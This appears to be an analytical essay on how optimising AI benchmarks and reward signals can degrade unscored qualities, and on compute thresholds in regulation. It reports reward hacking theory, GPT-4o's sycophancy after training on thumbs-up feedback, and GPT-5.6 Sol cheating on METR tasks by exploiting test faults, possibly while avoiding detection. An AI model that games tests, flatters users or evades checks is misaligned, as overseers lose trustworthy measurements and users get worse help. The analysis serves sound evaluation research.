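The gains in reward and in the true result are both in standard deviations, r is the correlation under the old behaviour, and χ² (the chi-squared divergence) measures how far the new behaviour departs from the old. With a correlation of 0.8, a reward gain of one standard deviation and a χ² of 1, the true result must improve by at least half a standard deviation. If χ² is 4, the lower limit falls to −0.25, so the true result could get worse. When the researchers penalised departures from the old behaviour, the true result beat the starting point in every setting. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) instead trained against the worst case among all rewards with a given correlation, and report better worst-case results than with the penalty (*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward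 Hacking with Correlated Proxies*).

These simulators maximise a reward far more directly than a laboratory does a leaderboard score, so the size of the losses is weak evidence about benchmarks. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, treats the two cases as structurally similar without claiming that they have the same cause, which seems about right. The bound still suggests that a higher score from a modest change to a familiar training method is better evidence of higher quality than the same score from a system trained very differently.

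### When the loss has no floor

In the four-dimension example, neglect can reduce total quality by at most 29%. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) examines when the loss can grow without limit. In its model, a person cares about L attributes of the world, and a machine optimises a proxy that depends on only J of them, where J < L. The person's utility U is continuous and strictly increasing, so more of any attribute is always better. Resources are limited, so a state s is possible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where C is also continuous and strictly increasing, which means that more of any attribute always uses more resources. Each attribute has a lowest possible value.

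Their first theorem applies to any continuous, strictly increasing proxy. If the machine's optimisation settles on a final state, every unscored attribute is at its lowest possible value in that state. If one were higher, the machine could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise a scored attribute. That would improve the proxy, so the state would not be final.

The second theorem requires a *compactness* condition: for every level of utility u, the set of possible states worth at least u must be closed and bounded. Roughly, changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to something either impossible or bad. Under this condition, for any u, however low, optimising any incomplete proxy eventually brings utility down to u or below, provided that at least one unscored attribute can fall far enough. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also claim that the guarantee holds only under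 this condition.

The proof that compactness implies loss is sound. The proof of the converse has a gap, because it constructs a proxy using an extension theorem that guarantees the proxy is continuous but not that it is strictly increasing.

The condition usually holds because of diminishing returns. It fails if attributes trade off one for one, as when utility is the sum of the attributes and resources limit that sum to 100. Raising one attribute by 1,000 and lowering another by 1,000 then leaves utility unchanged, so optimising for only half the attributes does no harm overall.

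Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but the proxy covers only the first two. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The four-dimension example has the same constraint, since effort there is the square of quality. Suppose the system starts at (1, 1, 7, 7), with high diversity and well-being and a total of 16. Optimising revenue and engagement first raises the total to 20, at (5, 5, 5, 5), and then lowers it to 14.1. Optimising a partial score can therefore help while the dimensions it covers are more neglected than the others.

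This example doesn't quite meet the conditions of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem, although they present it as one that does. The square of a negative number is positive, so pushing well-being below zero would use resources instead of freeing them. The optimiser therefore stops reducing well-being at zero.

Changing the model slightly, so that each quality is the natural logarithm of effort instead of its square root, lets the total fall without limit. An even split of 100 units gives a score of 6.4 and a total of 12.9, and no plan can raise the score above 7.8. With half a unit left on each unscored dimension, the total is 6.4. With a thousandth of a unit on each, it is −6.0, and it keeps falling as effort approaches zero, for almost no gain in score. Which model is better depends on the quality. The harm from neglecting prose style is probably limited, since at worst nobody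 wants to read the text, but the harm from neglecting security may not be.

The same paper offers two remedies. The machine could hold every unscored attribute constant. Any improvement in a suitable proxy would then be guaranteed to improve utility, but the machine would have to protect attributes that nobody has listed. Or people could keep changing the proxy so that it always covers the attributes where a unit of resources adds most to utility. In the recommendation example, that means scoring revenue and engagement at the start and reconsidering when all four attributes reach 5. Each step then improves utility, provided the machine doesn't waste resources and changes the world slowly enough. Index builders who replace saturated tests do something similar, though they know much less about what people value than the theorem assumes.

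### Predicting which qualities will suffer

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the multi-task model to the training of AI systems. The agent is now the AI system itself, and the score usually comes from a *reward model*, a program that grades its outputs during training. They assume that the system divides its effort as if it maximised a mixture of the score and its designer's real goals:

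effective weight = λr + (1 − λ)w on a scored dimension

effective weight = (1 − λ)w on an unscored one

Here w is the dimension's true worth, r is its weight in the score, and λ is the *alignment gap*. The system would pursue only the designer's goals at λ = 0 and only the score at λ = 1. The *distortion index* D is the effective weight divided by w. It equals 1 − λ on every unscored dimension and is higher on every scored one. If w and r are both 1 and λ is 0.5, a scored dimension counts twice as much as an unscored one of equal worth, as in the second row of the first table.

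Wang and Huang's main result, that an unscored dimension never gets more effort than it would under the ideal plan, holds. They also claim that the system's plan always differs from the ideal plan and produces less total quality. That claim requires a further assumption, for example that the ideal plan puts some effort into every dimension. If the ideal plan already puts all effort into one scored dimension, following the score changes neither the plan nor the total quality.

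Their prediction for individual scored dimensions is wrong. According to their first corollary, a scored dimension gets less than its ideal effort whenever its weight in the score is below its true worth, so that D is below 1. Take the four-dimension example with true weights of 1, reward weights of 0.9 and an alignment gap of 0.5. The effective weight is 0.95 on a scored dimension and 0.5 on an unscored one, so D is 0.95 and the corollary predicts less than 25 units. But effort is proportional to the square of the effective weight:

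scored effort = 100 × 0.95² / (2 × 0.95² + 2 × 0.5²) ≈ 39.2

Each unscored dimension gets about 10.8. The corollary does not account for the fixed budget, under which only relative weights matter. One more unit of effort has one value under the system's plan, measured by the system's effective weights, and another under the ideal plan, measured by the true weights. A dimension gets more than its ideal share if D exceeds the ratio of the first value to the second. That ratio is about 0.76 here, so a dimension with a D of 0.95 gets too much effort and one with a D of 0.5 gets too little.

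With this correction, the index could still be useful. Wang and Huang propose computing it before release by measuring how strongly the reward model responds to each dimension and asking experts how much they value each one. The index can indicate that a system will overdo something the score overweights, such as length. It can't show which unscored dimension will suffer most, because D is the same for all of them, and it misses any dimension the experts forgot to list.

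Wang and Huang also argue that the problem grows as systems get more tools. Each tool adds at least one dimension of quality (whether the system uses it properly), and so does each pair of tools that interact. If every pair interacts, 10 tools create 55 dimensions, 20 create 210 and 100 create 5,050. If testers run five checks per tool, each covering one dimension, they cover 91% of the dimensions with 10 tools, 48% with 20 and 10% with 100. As tools are added, coverage approaches zero if the number of checks grows more slowly than the square of the number of tools.

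That much is correct, given the assumptions. The further claim that distortion must therefore get worse rests on an unproven step, and the square-root example contradicts it. If λ is 0.5, the system loses 5.1% of the ideal total when two of four dimensions are scored, but only 0.9% when two of 100 are scored. In the second case, effort can be diverted to only two dimensions, and the other 98 keep most of what they would ideally get. The example supports the claim better when effort follows only the score. The loss is then 29% with two of four dimensions scored and 86% with two of 100.

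The same numbers contradict their second corollary, for which they offer an intuition but no proof. The corollary implies that a larger alignment gap does more harm when the score covers fewer dimensions. But with 100 dimensions, raising λ from 0 to 0.5 lowers total quality by 5.1% if 50 are scored and by only 0.9% if two are.

A single check at the end, such as whether the whole task succeeded, could cover all the interactions at once. Wang and Huang argue that such a check amounts to evaluating one dimension because it returns only one number, but one number can depend on many qualities. If the check correctly reflects every quality that matters, maximising it produces the ideal plan. Real checks rarely reflect all of these qualities. For example, a test of whether a program runs may not measure whether anyone can maintain it. This is a reason to ask what the check leaves out, and the same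 question applies to a list of 50 separate scores.

### How well the premises hold

Under the first and fourth premises, each unit of effort improves only one dimension, but some training improves many at once. Suppose the developer can also put effort into a shared skill, such as following instructions carefully, and that each unit adds *a* units of effective effort to each of the four dimensions. For a developer who cares only about the two scored dimensions, a unit of shared effort is worth 2*a* and a unit of specialised effort is worth 1. The developer therefore chooses shared training if *a* is above one half.

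At *a* = 0.6, the developer puts all 100 units into the shared skill, each quality is √60, and the total is 31.0. That is also the ideal plan, so the distortion disappears. At *a* = 0.4, the ideal is still to put everything into the shared skill, for a total of 25.3. But specialised training gives a score of 14.1, compared with 12.6 for training the shared skill, so the developer specialises and total quality falls 44% short of the ideal. Shared skills therefore protect the unscored dimensions only when training them is the most efficient way to raise the score. When it isn't, having a shared skill available widens the gap between actual and ideal quality. A strong general factor across models would fit either case, since it doesn't show which kind of training raises the score more at the margin.

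The third premise is too strong, because developers care about more than scores. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model allows for this by assuming that people will do some work for its own sake. Customers also notice bad qualities that no benchmark reports, and they may cancel their subscriptions. If such concerns lead a developer to give scored dimensions only twice the weight of unscored ones, the loss in the example is only 5%. But that developer scores 12.6 and ranks below a rival that ignores the unscored dimensions and scores 14.1. If buyers choose mainly by the score, the developer loses business to that rival. The strength of the third premise therefore depends on how much buyers and investors rely on the score. For AI systems, Wang and Huang suggest estimating λ by comparing how a system behaves with and without evaluation, but they report no such measurement.

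AI developers' budgets have grown quickly, which can make the distortion harder to notice without removing it. Suppose a developer who gives scored dimensions double weight goes from 100 units of effort to 250. It now spends 100 on each scored dimension and 25 on each unscored one, so reliability and writing are as good as they were under an even split of the original 100. Total quality is 30, well above the 20 that was the best possible with 100 units, but 5% below what 250 units could have achieved.

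If the argument is right, unscored qualities will be worse than they could have been for the same money. They may still improve over time, so a rise in reliability from one model to the next wouldn't refute the argument. A decline in an unscored quality while the score rises would be harder to attribute to other causes, particularly if the developer's budget grew over the same period.

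## Cases where a score rose and another quality did not

Most of the known cases come from developers' accounts of their own mistakes, audits of leaderboards, and researchers who regraded a system's work by a stricter standard. A better-controlled test of this argument would be to train two copies of a model on the same budget, one for a score and one for everything users want, and then compare them on the qualities that the score leaves out.

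Critics often group these cases together, although different things went wrong in them. In a *trade-off*, training that raises a system's score makes the same system worse at something else. In *selective submission*, a developer publishes the best result from several versions, or earns the score with a version that customers can't use. A *flawed test* gives credit to work that lacks the quality readers think the test measures, or denies credit to work that has that quality. Only a trade-off is direct evidence that raising a score harms other qualities.

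### Votes for longer answers

In 2024 GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, ranked surprisingly high on the voting site Arena (then called Chatbot Arena, later LMArena). Interconnects' *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena* examines individual votes and suggests two reasons. The model had a distinctive style, full of lists and line breaks, and its rival Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused slightly too many requests.

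That August, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, introduced a correction called *style control*. Arena normally predicts votes from the difference between two models' strength scores, β:

P(A beats B) = σ(β_A − β_B)

where σ is the logistic function. Style control adds a term for each measured difference in style:

P(A beats B) = σ(β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄)

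The four z's are the differences between the two answers in length and in the number of headers, bold phrases and lists. Each γ is how strongly voters respond to that feature. For length, z is the difference divided by the combined length of the two answers, so 40 words against 20 counts for much more than 520 against 500. If γ for length were 0.75 (an invented value), a model that always wrote twice as much as an equally strong rival would win 56% of the votes between them. Without the correction, it would appear to lead by about 43 rating points.

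With style control, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude Opus and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. On hard prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first. Length had a far larger effect than formatting.

It's unclear how much of this shift corrects a real distortion. A longer answer may win because it contains more, such as the steps of a calculation, in which case style control removes credit the model earned. Li and colleagues acknowledge this and say randomised trials would be needed to settle it. Their four features also don't include refusals, so they can't rule out refusals as the other explanation for Claude's low rank. Wu and Aji's *Style Over Substance* provides experimental evidence that at least some of the effect is bias. People and language models compared deliberately flawed answers, and they gave style too much weight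 relative to factual accuracy.

The votes measure which answer people prefer, so a vote for the better-presented answer is valid. The test is flawed only if readers treat the votes as a measure of accuracy. The data do not show that GPT-4o-mini became less accurate as it became more popular.

### The Llama 4 that voters saw

When Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, it promoted the model's second place on Arena, but the version ranked there was an unreleased "experimental chat version". According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), the released version ranked 32nd on 12 April. Arena published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's contests, in which it consistently wrote long, heavily formatted answers with many emoticons.

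Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to suit human preferences (statement reproduced on the blog of software developer Willison, 2025). heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that the rules did not expressly forbid customised models and that Meta had labelled this one experimental. Readers could not tell from the label that the freely available model might do much worse.

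Thirty places is a large gap, although ranks exaggerate it because neighbouring scores often differed only slightly. Style control moved the experimental version only from second place to fifth, so length and formatting probably don't explain the whole gap. The rest could come from better answers, or from emoticons and a warmer tone, which style control did not cover. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* later added emoji and sentiment to the controlled features.

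The Decoder also reports poor results on long stories. With 120,000 tokens (word fragments) of text, Maverick answered 28.1% of comprehension questions correctly, compared with 90.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The testers were presumably using the released version, not the one that did well in the votes, so the low score doesn't show that optimising for votes made comprehension worse. Meta's head of generative AI blamed uneven quality on services that were still setting the model up, and denied that Meta had trained on test sets. The episode is a clear case of selective submission, but showing a trade-off would require results for both versions on the same tests of accuracy.

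### Picking the best of 27 variants

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) counted 27 private Meta variants on Arena in the run-up to Llama 4, and ten from Google between January and March 2025. A developer could test variants privately and release only the one that did best.

Publishing only the best score from several variants raises the published score even if all the variants are equally good. Suppose each rating has a random error with standard deviation s. On average, the best of two ratings will be 0.56s too high, the best of ten 1.5s and the best of 27 about 2s. To show the effect, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a small model, Aya Vision 8B. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models ranked between them. The margins of error were about 21 points either way, so s was about 11, and the best of 27 such copies would score about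 20 points too high on average.

Arena replied that the margins of the two copies overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise. That is correct, but a developer can still gain from noise by choosing the highest of several scores. Arena estimates this gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and says it disappears as new votes come in. The larger figure for the Aya copies is compatible with this estimate, since the error shrinks as votes accumulate. Singh and colleagues are less convincing on the size of the gain. They put it at about 100 points for ten variants in one passage and about 50 points for 20 variants in another. Arena points out that both figures come from a simulation whose result depends on how widely the researchers chose to spread the variants.

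New votes remove luck, but not a real difference in how much voters like two variants. Singh and colleagues also entered two versions of the larger Aya Vision 32B, which had similar results on other benchmarks. The versions scored 1097 and 1059, a gap only just larger than chance would plausibly produce, and nine models ranked between them. Arena says that any substantial gain must come from a better model, and that a good benchmark should help developers find their best one. Whether this justifies testing many variants depends on what "better" means. If voters favour long and friendly answers, a developer who picks the top scorer of 27 variants will tend to pick one that gives such answers, even if another variant is more accurate. Willison complained that Arena's first response skipped this point about cherry-picking, which he considered the most interesting one in the paper.

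Both sides have an interest in the dispute. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which enters its own models on Arena. Arena promised that if a developer tested more than ten models in parallel, it would mark the released model's score as provisional until the model had 2,000 new votes after release.

Singh and colleagues also trained three copies of a small Cohere model for the same number of steps, changing only the share of training data that came from Arena. They then measured how often each copy beat Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena users, with GPT-4o as the judge.

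| Share of Arena data | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while the score on the multiple-choice test MMLU fell only slightly. This fall is weak evidence of a trade-off, since the copy with the most Arena data scored higher on MMLU than the copy with 30%. MMLU may also be the wrong test for detecting a loss. The Arena examples replaced data covering instruction following, mathematics, code and several languages, so tests of those skills would have been more informative.

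Arena replies that ArenaHard uses no human votes and therefore can't show how much a model would gain on the real leaderboard. Singh and colleagues cite a 98.6% correlation between the two, but it may not hold for models trained on Arena's data. Some of the gain could also come from learning to produce answers that GPT-4o rates highly. *Style Outweighs Substance* reports that the preferences of language-model judges don't correlate with more concrete measures of alignment.

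### Training on thumbs-up

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o is the best documented case of a product getting worse in a way its developer's measures did not detect. The new version was *sycophantic*. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened.

During the last stage of training, several reward signals rate the model's answers. The update added one based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, so giving more weight to their approval probably rewarded agreement.

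OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, and its other checks did not catch the problem. The automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' approval and went ahead. It finished releasing the update on 25 April, tried to reduce the harm with new instructions to the model on 27 April, and began to restore the old version the next day.

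Of these cases, OpenAI's update looks most like a real trade-off, because the same model apparently became more popular with test users and less honest with them. OpenAI gave no figures for the rise in approval or in sycophancy, so outsiders cannot judge the size of either. The thumbs-up signal is a likely cause, but the update also changed how the model used memory and recent information. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, and OpenAI thinks each may have contributed to the result. It did not report a test that isolated the effect of the thumbs-up signal.

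The timing of the feedback may also have been part of the problem. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. A user rates an answer within seconds and may regret following it only later. Ratings collected after a month might have counted against the update.

### Patches that pass the tests

Even coding benchmarks, which seem less open to such problems because a program checks the result, can miss qualities that matter. On SWE-bench Verified, a system writes a *patch*, a set of changes meant to fix a known problem in a piece of software, and the patch counts as correct if it passes the project's tests. The *maintainers* of real projects also read a patch before they merge it into the main code, and they may reject working code that others would struggle to understand or maintain.

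METR's *Research Update* (2025) compared passing tests with being ready to merge on 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests in 38% (±19 percentage points) of its attempts. METR's researchers then reviewed 15 patches by hand and judged none ready to merge. Only four of the 15 had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation and three had formatting problems. METR estimated that fixing a patch that had passed would take a person 26 minutes on average, about a third of the 1.3 hours the original work took.

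Four patches are too few to estimate a rate precisely. If half of all passing patches were good enough to merge, there would still be a 6% chance that none of the four was. METR's researchers also stood in for the maintainers, and the two projects have unusually high standards.

A later and larger study, METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), recruited four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified. They reviewed 296 patches by five AI models and 47 by people, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. The projects had already merged all 47 human patches, but the maintainers accepted only 68% of them, which shows how much such decisions vary.

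METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%. For example, a model with 34% of its patches accepted by the maintainers got an adjusted rate of 50%. After this adjustment, the acceptance rate was on average 24 percentage points below the SWE-bench score, and about half of the patches that passed the tests were not good enough to merge. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points. The 68% figure is uncertain because it comes from only 47 human patches, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to 81%. At 55%, the model in the example would get an adjusted rate of 62% instead of 50%.

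The maintainers rejected some patches because they were hard to read or ignored the project's conventions, which the tests were never meant to check. They rejected others because they broke unrelated code or did not fix the original problem, which the tests should have caught. Both kinds of rejection show that the tests are a flawed measure of usable work, but they do not establish a trade-off, since METR did not show that training for the tests made the code worse.

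The models also had only one attempt, while human developers usually revise a patch after a reviewer comments on it. The models might do much better with a round of feedback. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the problems and doesn't claim that the models can't write acceptable patches. But a buyer who takes a SWE-bench score of 60% to mean that 60% of patches will be ready to use is likely to be disappointed.

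Flawed tests can also make a system look worse than it is. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* explains that a project's tests often check for one particular change and may reject other valid solutions. METR looked for such errors in a small sample and found them on one of 27 problems. Multiple-choice tests can also reject correct answers. The Decoder reports that Artificial Analysis raised the index score of Llama 4 Scout, a smaller model than Maverick, from 36 to 43 with no change to the model after starting to accept answers in the form "The best answer is A".

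### A time horizon of 11, 71 or 270 hours

Systems can also exploit weaknesses in a test. In June, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of software task that the model completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting a fault in the test environment or using a method that the task forbids. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR treated the runs in which the model cheated.

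| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

In a hypothetical example, a system makes ten attempts at a group of long tasks. It succeeds honestly in four, cheats in four and fails in two. Its success rate is 40% if the testers count cheating as failure, 67% if they leave those runs out (four out of six) and 80% if they count cheating as success. The tasks are beyond the system's time horizon at the first rate and within it at the other two.

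None of the three rules for scoring runs with cheating measures ability accurately. A system that cheats on a task might also have been able to do it honestly, so counting those runs as failures can understate its ability. Counting them as successes measures the ability to pass by any means, including cheating. Leaving them out works only if the system would have done about as well on those tasks as on the rest, and it left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR regards none of the numbers as robust. It concluded from other benchmark results and the long-term trend that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models.

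METR usually counts runs with cheating as failures. Under that rule, GPT-5.6 Sol is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. It looks like a large advance only if METR leaves those runs out or counts them as successes. But counting them as failures, like the guardrails in AutomationBench-AA, can give the same score to an honest system that can't do longer tasks and to a stronger one that often breaks the rules.

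The result doesn't show why GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so often. Training with automatic checks might have rewarded it for finding loopholes, a possibility METR had raised in 2025. METR also says that the harness's prompts and the exact wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats, so the test setup may account for part of the high rate. A lower rate in a later model could mean that it cheats less or, as METR worries, that it has learned to avoid detection.

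### Qualities that improved along with the score

In these cases, a score often differed greatly from a quality it did not measure, but there is much less evidence that raising the score made that quality worse. GPT-4o is the only case with a reported clear decline after a change in training, and that report includes no figures. The Arena training experiment held the amount of training fixed, and the other measured quality stayed about level. The Llama 4 gap was between two versions of a model, and the gap for the patches was between two standards applied to the same work.

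The patches also provide the best evidence that another quality can rise with the score. SWE-bench Verified gives no credit for readable code, yet METR found that the progress from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was mostly in code quality. The maintainers' acceptance rate rose along with the test score. It may have risen 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly, but that difference has a standard error of 5.5 points. Among models that were the best when released, the difference is 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, which is no evidence of a widening gap.

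A likely reason is that customers read the code, which gives developers a commercial reason to improve it even if no benchmark rewards them for doing so. This incentive may not affect every developer equally. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced almost the same number of patches that passed the tests, 61 and 63, but GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse.

These examples can't show how often optimising a score does harm, because researchers and journalists tend to investigate when something looks wrong. An update that raised a score and also made a model more honest would attract little attention. To estimate how often harm occurs, researchers would need to choose a sample of updates without knowing how they turned out, and measure the same unscored qualities before and after each one.

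## How capability can grow while the number used as a limit stays still

If a law or company policy attaches duties to every system above some number, developers have a reason to stay below it, whereas a leaderboard gives them a reason to score higher. They can stay below it without making a worse product by holding the measured quantity just under the limit and improving things the limit doesn't cover, such as price, speed or tools. This can also happen unintentionally, because developers look for cheaper ways to get the same results anyway.

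### Ten attempts for the price of one

Suppose a law requires special safeguards for any system that solves at least 20% of a set of hacking tasks, with one attempt at each. A system solves 19%, and an attempt costs $10. The developer then releases a version that still solves 19% but costs $1 per attempt, so a user with $10 for each task can try ten times. If every task has a 19% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is

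1 − (1 − 0.19)¹⁰ ≈ 0.88

The system is still below the limit, but the same budget now solves 88% of the tasks.

Real attempts are rarely this independent. A system that misreads a task will often misread it the same way next time, and some tasks are simply beyond it. The gain from trying again depends on what lies behind the average:

| How the 19% comes about | Solved with one attempt | Solved with ten |
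|---|---|---|
| Every task has a 19% chance | 19% | 88% |
| Half the tasks have a 38% chance, the rest none | 19% | 50% |
| The system always solves 19% of tasks and never the rest | 19% | 19% |

The user also has to recognise which attempt worked. A hacker can usually see whether an attack got into the target, although failed attempts may set off alarms. Someone with ten recipes for a chemical may have to try each one in a laboratory, so extra attempts help much less.

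Some models differ in price by more than tenfold. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared open-weight models with older closed ones, which people can use only through services the developer controls. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, on tasks that both models solved every time, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28, based on advertised prices. At those prices, about 45 DeepSeek attempts cost as much as one Claude attempt. Extra attempts don't help on tasks the cheaper model already solves, but they would matter on harder tasks that it solves only occasionally.

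A regulator could close this gap by basing the limit on what a system achieves for a fixed budget. The $1 version would then score up to 88% and need the safeguards. But a price cut could push a system over the limit years after its release, even if nobody had changed the model, so somebody would have to keep testing old systems.

### Training compute in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act has a limit based on *training compute*, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Article 51, as published by the AI Act Service Desk, provides two ways for a general-purpose model to count as having *systemic risk*, which brings extra duties for its developer. One is to have "high impact capabilities", judged with technical tools that include benchmarks. The Act presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The other is for the European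 Commission to decide, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel, that the model has equivalent capabilities or impact.

The Commission has to consider a longer list of criteria for these decisions. Prighter's *Annex XIII* lists the first four as the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, the training compute (or its estimated cost, duration or energy use) and the kinds of input and output. The AI Act Service Desk adds that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive. So although the Act uses one number to decide which models get attention automatically, it doesn't treat capability as a single number.

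The threshold of 10²⁵ operations can misclassify models on either side of it. The developer of a model above the threshold can contest the presumption of systemic risk by showing from the model's capabilities that it poses none, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). There is no presumption for a model below the threshold, so in practice somebody has to notice that it is unusually capable and make the case, and a developer just under the threshold benefits from any delay.

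Better training methods also raise the limit in practice. If a new method gives the same performance with a tenth of the compute, a model trained with 9 × 10²⁴ operations can do what used to take 9 × 10²⁵. The limit of 10²⁵ then corresponds to the capability that used to take 10²⁶ operations, although the law has not changed. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the thresholds when necessary to reflect the state of the art, and mentions better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons. The figure was still 10²⁵ in the text of July 2026.

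It isn't obvious whether the limit should be raised or lowered. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) describes it as an initial figure, meant to capture the most advanced models. The limit would have to rise as training runs grow if the aim is still to capture only those models, but fall as methods improve if the aim is to capture every model above a fixed level of danger.

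### A better model from a smaller training run

OpenAI's GPT-5 probably took less compute to train than the model before it, GPT-4.5, but was better at many useful tasks such as coding and search, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Every earlier GPT model had used more training compute than its predecessor.

Epoch AI's explanation is *post-training*, the further training that a model gets after it has learned to predict text in *pre-training*. Until recently, most language models took about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. From about September 2024, new techniques for training models to reason made post-training far more productive. Epoch AI estimates that these techniques cut the pre-training needed for a given performance roughly tenfold. In its example, a developer who would have spent $200 million on pre-training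 and $2 million on post-training can get the same result with $20 million and $2 million. The estimate is based on limited data, and the reduction varies by benchmark.

The comparison covers only the final training run. If experiments are included, OpenAI probably used more compute to develop GPT-5, since its estimated spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. Epoch AI attributes the choice to better returns and commercial pressure, and both models were probably above 10²⁵ operations anyway, so this isn't a case of a developer avoiding a law. Still, ordering models by training compute can put the weaker one first. Llama 4 Behemoth is another example, since Meta trained it with more compute than most leading models but it did not clearly outperform them.

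Some capable models may fall below the EU threshold. The forum post *How to update if pre-training is dead* puts the pre-training of DeepSeek-R1-0528 and Kimi K2, two open-weight models of 2025, at about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, less than a third of the threshold. This is an outsider's estimate and doesn't include post-training. Neither model was clearly the best of its time, so a law aimed at the most advanced models might be right to leave them out.

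Post-training is one of several ways to raise capability with little or no effect on the count:

| Route | What happens | Effect on the training count |
|---|---|---|
| Post-training | The developer trains the model further, for example on reasoning problems | Counts, but a little can replace a lot of pre-training |
| Distillation | A smaller model learns from a larger model's answers | Counts for the smaller model, less clearly for the larger one |
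| Inference compute | The finished model works longer on each problem or tries more often | None |
| Tools | The harness gives the model a command line, a search engine or other programs | None |

Distillation is the hardest of these to count. Epoch AI asks whether a small model's total should include the compute used to train the larger model that generated its synthetic data. The Act's recitals count synthetic data generation. That includes the compute used to produce the examples, but it doesn't clearly include the much larger amount used to train the model that produced them.

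Epoch AI expected the fall in training compute to be temporary. Developers were scaling up post-training so fast that it would soon take up most of the training budget, and further progress would then require larger runs again. If so, training compute would become a better guide to which new models are strongest, though it would still not reflect what users later do with inference compute and tools.

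### Why regulators use compute anyway

A developer knows a model's training compute before the model exists. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that, under the Act, developers are expected to know in advance that they will cross the threshold, because training takes considerable planning. A developer can test a model's capability only once the model is at least partly trained. By then the developer has spent the money, and a dangerous model may already be running on the company's own computers.

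Compute is also hard to fake. A developer can make a model do badly on a test by training it to refuse, choosing a poor harness or allowing too little time, but a large training run needs many chips and a lot of electricity, and it produces invoices. The developer can still argue about what belongs in the total, such as the compute used to generate synthetic data, but it would struggle to hide a run ten times the permitted size.

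The threshold was also meant only as a first filter. The AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 111* says that thresholds should be "strong predictors" of capability and risk, and it presents the Commission's individual decisions as a complement to them. The filter spares thousands of small developers from tests they would pass, but it misses some models, and the Commission can catch those only if it knows what models below the threshold can do. This defence therefore supports using compute to decide whom to examine first, but it is a much weaker argument for treating every model under 10²⁵ operations as safe.

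### Separate limits for separate dangers

AI companies' own safety policies mostly set limits on particular dangerous capabilities. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published on 22 September, gives separate results for chemical and biological weapons, AI research and cybersecurity. OpenAI rates cybersecurity on a scale whose upper levels are High and Critical. *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra is the first model OpenAI has rated Critical.

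| Developer and domain | Threshold | Result in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, chemical and biological (CB-1) | Capabilities related to making known kinds of weapon | Opus 5.5 treated as having reached it |
| Anthropic, chemical and biological (CB-2) | Capabilities related to making novel weapons | Opus 5.5 judged below it |
| Anthropic, AI research | A sustained doubling of the pace of development because of AI | Opus 5.5 judged below it |
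| OpenAI, cybersecurity (Critical) | Attacks on well-protected systems without human guidance | Astra judged to have reached it |

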